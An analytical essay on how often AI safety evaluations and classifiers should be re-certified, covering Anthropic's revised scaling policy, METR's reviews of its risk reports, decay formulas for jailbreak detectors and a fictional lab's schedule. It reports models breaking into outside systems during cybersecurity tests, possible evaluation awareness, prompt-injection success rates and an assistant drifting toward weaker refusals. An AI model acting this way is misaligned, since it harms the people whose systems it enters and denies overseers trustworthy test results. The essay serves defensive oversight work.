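Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) linked capability thresholds to required sets of safeguards. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that promise with regular risk reports, public goals for improving safeguards, and industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

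Anthropic must still discuss in each report whether its models have crossed the thresholds. One threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. Anthropic must then commission an outside review, but only if it has cut so much from the public report that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance structure, can also request a review.

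Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that if a careful company paused while its competitors continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The second is that Anthropic cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

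Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them. That objection is fair for full assessments but less convincing for quick checks, such as re-marking a sample of answers or counting how many tasks models still fail.

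The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, values the new policy's greater transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not keep, but worries that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Calvin objects that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

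Risk reports are probably better suited to ageing evaluations than fixed tests. When a test saturates, the company can say so and use other evidence, as Anthropic did with its staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6. But the company can also choose that evidence after seeing the results, so no particular score has to count as a failure. Anthropic has revised the definition of its automated-research threshold twice since February, in April and July, and says the threshold has been hard to define. Outside readers should therefore compare each conclusion with the definition in force when testing began.

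A report may also describe models that are no longer the company's best. It covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, when the information could be about seven months old. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests, they will have grown almost fourfold in that time. The additional analyses for significantly more capable models reduce this problem, but only if the company recognises that a model is significantly more capable, which it judges using the same evaluations.

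### METR's reviews of the July assessment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two parts of it. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

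They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A "low risk" result is weak evidence if the methods would often produce it even when the risk is high. Suppose they would produce it 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. The result would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by only 1.5 (0.90 / 0.60), which should raise a prior confidence of 80% to 86%. If the methods produced that result in only 5% of high-risk cases, the same prior confidence should rise to almost 99%.

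METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and its comments on the draft led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

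Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply. Its *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged some of the uncertainty, listing as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment as "low rather than very low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1, citing incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither the listed limitation nor the rating answers the objection that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk.

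On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review appeared almost four months after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released stronger models by then. It was useful for judging the company's methods, but too late to influence the release of those models.

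### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can shorten that delay by working inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes (see also Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

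In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators this kind of access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, seems to ask for less. As Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and periodic tests alone could satisfy that pledge.

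The best argument for continuous access is that periodic tests reveal only what the testers thought to look for. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed in August, while gathering records for METR, that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing for an outside assessor exposed the gap in the first search, although METR did not find the incident itself.

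An evaluator can have access to a company's systems without being independent of the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI laboratories. The ban on vetoes, announced a month after Gyges wrote, answers part of this criticism. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

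Outsiders may also be unable to check an embedded assessor's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The October review had no redactions, but the reviewers had little access. Cotra (2026) describes a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, and even an auditor with complete access would need them.

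Periodic tests are easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Continuous access seems most useful for finding out whether a test still works, and repeated tests for comparing companies and tracking change, so a developer that offers only one leaves a gap.

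### Calibration and repeated security tests

Laboratories calibrate their measuring instruments by comparing them with a reference of known value, such as a certified weight. International guidance lets each laboratory decide how often to do this, based on the instrument's history, how heavily it is used, and how much harm an error would do.

One method adjusts the interval after every check. If a scale may be off by at most 10 grams and is off by 6 after a year, the laboratory can wait longer next time. If it is off by 12, the laboratory shortens the interval. With many similar instruments, it can instead aim for a certain share to be accurate when their next check is due. Suppose 90% are still accurate after 12 months and the target is 95%. If they fail at a constant rate, the interval should be

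12 × ln 0.95 / ln 0.90 = 5.8 months.

AI evaluations lack most of what this calculation needs. No reference model has a certified level of dangerous ability, although a model with a planted flaw can partly substitute for one. Few evaluations have been checked often enough to estimate a failure rate. A certified weight stays the same between checks, but each new model may defeat a test in ways its predecessors could not, so even a good record gives limited reassurance.

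Security testing is a closer match for classifiers and other safeguards. Under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, companies that handle card data must have qualified staff or outside testers try to break into their systems at least once a year and after any significant change. They must also scan for known weaknesses at least every three months, and test again after fixing a serious one. Testing after a change catches faults the company has introduced, but regular tests are still needed because new attacks can appear even when the system hasn't changed.

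These intervals are fixed minimums for very different companies, not estimates of how fast a particular defence decays. A year would be too long for many jailbreak classifiers, since attackers can share a new jailbreak within hours. The standard also depends on defining "significant change" sensibly. For an AI system, that should include a new model version, a new tool and a new fine-tuning run, because even a short safety update can disrupt an activation probe.

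AI developers could also adopt a rule from instrument calibration without knowing any decay rate. When an accredited laboratory finds that an instrument was inaccurate, it has to consider whether earlier results were wrong and tell customers if necessary. Anthropic has a limited version of this rule. In each risk report, it must reconsider certain internal deployments made since the last report in light of new information. A stronger rule would cover every release decision that relied on an evaluation later found to be faulty. To follow it, a developer would have to record which evaluations, and which versions of them, supported each decision.

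## Setting a re-certification schedule

Company frameworks and laws mostly leave the owner of a classifier or evaluation to decide when to test it again. The owner can build a schedule in six steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Set the worst acceptable performance.
3. Estimate how long performance will take to fall that far.
4. Subtract the time needed to run the test and make a repair.
5. List the events that require a new test whatever the date.
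6. Decide in advance what will follow a failed test.

The claim has to be specific enough for a test to disprove it, such as "Version 12 of the jailbreak filter, at its current threshold, misses at most 2% of the attacks people used last month and flags at most 0.1% of harmless requests." "Our jailbreak filter is effective" is too vague. For a rule-out evaluation, the claim should name the model version, the tools it had and the ability it lacks.

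The limit on a filter's miss rate should depend on how much harm the operator can tolerate. An operator who expects 500 attacks a month and can tolerate ten successes should set the limit at 2%. If attacks double, the limit falls to 1%. A percentage is a poor limit when a single success would be catastrophic, because an attacker can keep trying. If the filter misses 2% of attempts independently, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. The limit should then be an amount of effort the filter must withstand, such as 100 hours of expert work without a universal jailbreak.

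### Estimating the interval from decay

The unchanged jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With a limit of 2%, a straight line between those readings gives

9 × (2 − 0.2) / (5.5 − 0.2) = 3.1 months.

If misses instead grow by the same percentage every month, the limit arrives after

9 × ln(2/0.2) / ln(5.5/0.2) = 6.3 months.

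If a repair takes one month, including the test, the operator has to start it after 2.1 months in one case and 5.3 months in the other. Other curves through the same two points widen the range.

| How misses rise from 0.2% to 5.5% | Reach 2% after | Latest start for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fast at first, then slower (square root of time) | 1.0 months | Immediately |
| Straight line | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
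| Exponential | 6.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Sudden jump in the ninth month | More than 8 months | More than 7 months |

Two readings are not enough to tell which row is right. Piet and colleagues describe the drift as fairly slow, based on a plot of the detector's confidence, but each point on that plot is a 28-day average, which would smooth out a jump.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If attacks arrived evenly, each 28-day window had about 360, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 20 misses. A count of 20 is consistent with a true rate between 3.4% and 8.6%, which puts the straight-line answer between 1.9 and 5.1 months. The real range is wider, because most of the attacks reuse the same 76 texts and one popular text can cause many misses.

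A third reading would help more than a better formula. At three months, the straight line predicts 2.0% misses and the exponential predicts 0.6%. On 1,000 fresh attacks, that is about 20 misses versus 6, a clear difference. On 360 attacks, it is about 7 versus 2, which could easily be chance. Until such readings exist, the operator should plan on the straight line and take a first reading after a month, in case misses rise quickly at first. This may waste some labels, but testing too late would let attacks through.

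The test's strictness also moves the re-certification date forward. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, the operator can test 236 fresh attacks and allow one miss. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.2% will pass 92% of the time. If its miss rate has risen to 1%, half the limit, it will pass 32% of the time. On the exponential curve, the miss rate reaches 1% after 4.4 months, so a classifier tested after that will probably fail even though it may not have reached the limit.

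### Weighing the cost of checks against the cost of failure

An operator who can estimate what a failure costs can instead look for the interval that costs least. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and future performance, and notes that few papers address the problem directly. A simpler calculation, used in equipment maintenance, needs only three numbers.

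Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of failures per month, and *d* the cost of each month in which a failure goes undetected. If the operator checks every *T* months, checks cost *c*/*T* per month. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 months before the next check finds it. The total cost per month is therefore

*c*/*T* + *r*·*d*·*T*/2.

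A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *r*·*d*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r*·*d*)).

Suppose a check costs 1 unit, a month of undetected failure costs 10 units, and the classifier fails once in nine months. Then *T* = √(2 / (10/9)) = √1.8, or about 1.3 months.

| Months between checks | Cost of checks | Cost of undetected failure | Total per month |
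|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

Checking every month or every two months costs less than 10% more than checking at the estimated best interval of 1.3 months, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough. The main uncertainty is the failure rate. A single failure in nine months is compatible with rates from one every 30 years to five or six every nine months, and those extremes give intervals of 8.4 and 0.6 months. An operator with one failure on record should therefore treat 1.3 months as a starting guess.

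Repair time does not change *T*, because it adds the same loss to every failure however often the operator checks. That loss can still be large. If the faulty classifier stays in service during a month-long repair, the delay adds *r* × *d* × 1, or 1.1 units per month, about three-quarters as much as the checks and undetected failures combined. Cutting repairs to a day or two, roughly the speed of the commercial filter described earlier, would reduce losses far more than any adjustment to the interval.

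The value of *d* depends on which inputs people send. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines the cost of a stale model by its performance on the queries it receives. If the model has got worse only on inputs that nobody sends, retraining it helps little. Operators of safety classifiers can rarely assume that nobody will send those inputs, because attackers look for inputs that the classifier handles badly.

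The formula assumes that failures occur at random, at the same rate whatever the classifier's age. If the classifier instead decays gradually, it is safer than the formula implies just after certification and less safe later, so the limit-based calculation is a better guide. The formula also assumes that every check finds any existing failure. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding a failure, detection takes one extra check on average and the best interval shrinks to 0.8 months. This adjustment is valid only if each check has a fresh chance of finding the failure, and rerunning a fixed test set gives no fresh chance of detecting a new attack.

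Attackers who know that checks fall on the first of the month can start using a new jailbreak on the second and keep it for nearly the whole interval. Failures then last *T* months instead of *T*/2, and the best interval becomes √(*c* / (*r*·*d*)), or 0.9 months. Keeping the dates private removes this advantage. But attackers will also search harder as the target becomes more valuable, which raises *r*, and share what they find, which raises *d*. If both double, the best interval halves.

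The average cost of a harm is of little use for scheduling re-certification if the operator could not accept that harm even once. In that case, the limit should set the maximum interval, and the cost calculation can only shorten it.

### Why releases outrun the calendar

A new model can make a probe or a capability result out of date in a day, and new models come out more often than most reviews are scheduled. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of its pre-release tests, with each major model. The table lists Anthropic's releases from February to November 2026. The exact dates for the first four come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Most of the others come from Anthropic's own system cards and announcements, the latest of which is *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

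| Date in 2026 | Claude model | Days since the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | – |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 49 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 9 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
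| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 |

The average gap between releases is 23 days, so a team that reviewed its classifiers and evaluations every three months would have seen about four releases between reviews. Even a customer who used only Opus models got a new one every 57 days on average.

The models can change a lot in that time. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5, which came out only 90 days earlier, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). It was also the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity safeguards like those on the company's most capable models. A three-month certificate issued when Sonnet 5 came out would still have been valid for another two days when Sonnet 5.5 launched.

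Repeating every test in full every 23 days is impractical, and Anthropic instead matches its effort to the model. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) tested chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was well behind Anthropic's best model. It also reused the safeguards built for Opus 5.

This is a sensible way to save work, but a smaller model is not weaker at everything. On one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Developers should therefore run quick tests on every release and a full re-certification whenever a model beats the previous best on any test that matters to the claim.

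### Events that require a new test

The table lists the main triggers and what the owner should do first.

| | Triggers | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak classifier | New class of attack; new tool or data source for the guarded model; change in what the rules forbid; retraining of the classifier | Test fresh examples of the attack or new use, then rerun the older attacks |
| Activation probe | Any fine-tuning, compression or replacement of the guarded model; new class of attack | Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts, then measure the catch rate on labelled harmful ones |
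| Synthetic-media detector | New popular generator; new method of generation; change in how a platform compresses or edits files | Run the new material through the detector the same day |
| Capability evaluation | New model; better tools; score near the ceiling; new grader; cheating or test awareness that could change the decision | List the tasks the best model still fails, and check that they are sound |

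Fine-tuning a model may require only a new threshold for its existing probe, but a new model generation with a different architecture requires a new probe.

A change in wording can invalidate a certificate even if nothing technical has changed. In the six weeks between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups, and is now whether it could stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic regards this as a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions still hold. That may be right, but the owner of a test should have to write down why an old result satisfies the new wording.

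A score increase caused by a new grader can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Anthropic's reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 87.6% for Opus 4.7, and systems-analysis.ru attributes much of the rise to a change of grader. Regrading Opus 4.6's answers with the new grader would show how much of the rise came from that change.

When models score near the ceiling on a test, it may be best to withdraw the test. Recent Claude models have scored about 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting results on it. A developer that withdraws a rule-out test also has to withdraw the conclusion that depended on it, or find other support for that conclusion.

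An incident can show that a test left something out. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic widened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

Somebody also has to notice each event. A developer controls its own model updates, so it can set its release software to block new weights until the probe's test results are on file. The operator has to name a person to watch for new generators and jailbreaks, because these can appear at any time.

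### A sample schedule

Tarn is a fictional laboratory that runs a chatbot and an image-checking service. It updates its models about once a month. This is its schedule for three classifiers and one evaluation.

| | Jailbreak classifier | Activation probe | AI-image detector | Rule-out test of autonomous work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Misses at most 2% of current attacks | On one model version, flags about 1% of harmless prompts and catches at least 70% of harmful ones | Has lost no more than a tenth of its certified catch rate | The model's 50% time horizon is below 160 hours |
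| Next test starts | After 1 month | Before every model update, and after 1 month | After 3 months | Before every model release, and after 3 months |
| Certificate expires | After 2 months | When the model's weights change, or after 2 months | After 5 months | When the model or its tools improve, or after 4 months |
| Other triggers | New attack class, tool or content rule | New attack class | New popular generator | New grader; cheating that changes the result; best model's upper estimate reaches 50 hours |
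| Early signs | More disagreement with a second classifier; new jailbreaks on forums | Changed verdicts on a fixed set of prompts | Low catch rate on a new generator's output | Few remaining failures; one-sided interval |
| Responsible person | Head of safeguards | Manager of model releases | Head of media checking | Head of evaluations |
| Action on expiry | Refuse requests on the most dangerous topics until a version passes | Keep the old weights in service, or screen all traffic with a certified text classifier | Stop telling customers that an image is real, and send disputed images to people | Assume the model has the ability, and apply stronger safeguards or delay release |

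Tarn tests the jailbreak classifier monthly because the cost formula gives an interval of 1.3 months and the straight-line estimate leaves 2.1 months. Certification expires after two months, which leaves a month for repairs. The probe has to pass before an update goes live, since a single safety update could make it useless on the day of release. It also needs monthly tests because attackers change their methods even when the model stays the same.

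When a model reaches the 50-hour trigger on the rule-out test, Tarn has to start building harder tasks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and new tasks take six months to build, work has to start at a horizon of 160 / 2^(6/3.6), or about 50 hours, for the new tasks to be ready by 160 hours. The calendar date covers cases where the model has not changed but people can now use it with better tools.

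Some of these numbers come from research and others are Tarn's choices.

| Number | From studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak classifier: test after 1 month, expiry after 2 | Rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months | 2% limit; straight-line decay; one month for repair; all the costs |
| Probe: test at every update | 25 steps of safety training raised false alarms to 21 times the target at the worst layer | 70% catch rate; monthly test |
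| Image detector: test after 3 months, expiry after 5 | Half-life of 2.7 years for one detector on one platform | Acceptable loss of a tenth; two months to label and retrain |
| Rule-out test: new tasks at 50 hours | Doubling time of 3.6 months | 160-hour limit; six months to build tasks; three- and four-month dates |

No row in the table is based on studies alone, and each decay rate comes from a single classifier or test collection. Tarn should replace these rates with its own measurements as soon as it has three or four.

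Tarn also decided in advance how it would respond to each result of the jailbreak test, which uses 236 attacks. If the classifier misses at most one, Tarn renews the certificate. Two to nine misses are inconclusive, so the classifier stays in service while staff repair it and reviewers read more of the traffic. Ten or more misses would happen only about 2% of the time if the true miss rate were at the limit, so Tarn immediately restricts the most dangerous topics. Deciding this beforehand matters because a failed test usually comes when a launch is waiting on the result, which gives everyone involved a reason to explain the failure away.

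For the same reason, certificates should lapse automatically unless somebody renews them. Tarn allows one two-week extension, with written reasons, granted by someone who is not in charge of the product. The length is arbitrary, but without a maximum, people could keep postponing the expiry date.

### Expiry dates, triggers or continuous testing

A fixed expiry date triggers re-certification even if nobody has noticed a problem. It is easy to audit, and it makes the operator prove that the classifier or evaluation still works, rather than leaving others to prove that it doesn't. The main objection is that the date is based on past decay, while the next failure may have a new cause. Owners can also treat an unexpired certificate as a reason not to check for problems, as a team could have done with Sonnet 5.

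Re-certifying only in response to triggers focuses effort where something has changed, and suits a probe on a model that the developer updates every few weeks. But gradual decay doesn't set off a trigger. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, and Willison (2026) observed in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that it had no successor for almost a year. An operator who re-tested only when a new Haiku appeared would have waited 357 days.

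Attackers continued to improve in that time. Anthropic later tested both models against an automated attacker trained on earlier Claude models. The attacker used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts worked against Haiku 4.5 and fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. This shows how much a customer could have missed by waiting for a new release before re-certifying. It doesn't measure decay, because Haiku 4.5 may have been just as vulnerable on its first day.

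Drift alarms can trigger re-certification when change is gradual. *When to retrain a machine learning model* describes retraining after a detected shift as the conventional strategy. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* objects that such alarms usually ignore which queries people send, so they can prompt retraining that doesn't help users. Alarms on safety classifiers also miss rare harms that hardly change the traffic.

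Continuous testing should find failures soonest. The main objection is that the tests that can run constantly are mostly automated, and automated tests are weakest against new threats, which people still have to find and confirm. A permanent bug bounty would help, but staff would still have to check every report. Anthropic's first live bug bounty for prompt injection, which it reported with Opus 4.8, lasted one week.

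The cost formula supports combining the methods. A check that costs a thousandth as much should run about 32 times as often, which shortens a 1.3-month interval to a little over a day. Operators should therefore run known cases automatically every day, and test with fresh attacks and human labels every month. Probes and capability evaluations fail mainly when models change, so triggers should prompt most of their re-certifications. Every certificate should still have an expiry date, because only that forces a re-check when no alarm has gone off and nobody has spotted a trigger. An operator who can use only one method should use a short expiry date.

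### Models that learn during deployment

These schedules assume that the model stays fixed between updates. A model that changes its own weights as it learns from users has no fixed version to certify. Storing notes about a user or looking up documents doesn't cause this problem, because neither changes the model's weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests, then learns from thousands of conversations in which users object to its refusals. Most of these users have honest reasons, such as testing their own systems, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies the user. After six months it refuses far less often. The original test results no longer describe it, even though nobody attacked it or released a new version. As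 of January 2026, according to the essay, this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale.

It suggests several responses but doesn't fully develop any of them. Developers could log what a model learns, or separate the parts that govern safety from the parts that learn. Regulators could monitor behaviour continuously. A model could also have a drift bound, a limit on how far it can move from its tested state before it needs a new evaluation.

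A drift bound should measure behaviour, because the size of an internal change can be a poor guide to its effect, as the experiments with rotated activations showed. Suppose the certified model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. The operator could run the same requests through the current model every day and stop the learning if it refuses fewer than 930. The operator has to compare each day's result with the certified model's rather than the previous day's, because a model that loses one refusal a day would pass every day-to-day comparison but fall below 930 in about three weeks.

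The essay's objection to constant testing is that the model may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. An operator can mostly avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, then deleting it. That does not help if the model has learned to recognize tests another way, such as from users who try published test questions on it.

If the model learns separately for each customer, there may be thousands of copies. Testing all of them is impractical, but if 299 randomly chosen copies pass, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all copies would fail. This assumes the test catches every bad copy, and the 1% figure doesn't account for how much damage an untested copy could do.

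The essay also proposes checking after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, though it says the tools for this do not yet exist. Today's activation probes would be a risky substitute, because the updates they are supposed to monitor could also break them.

The certificate for such a model would therefore have to cover the learning process, including what the model may learn from, how much its behaviour may change and who can stop the learning. The operator also has to keep the last copy that passed, so that it can switch learning off and return to that copy when the certificate expires. Users would lose whatever the model had learned since, which gives the operator a commercial reason to test often.
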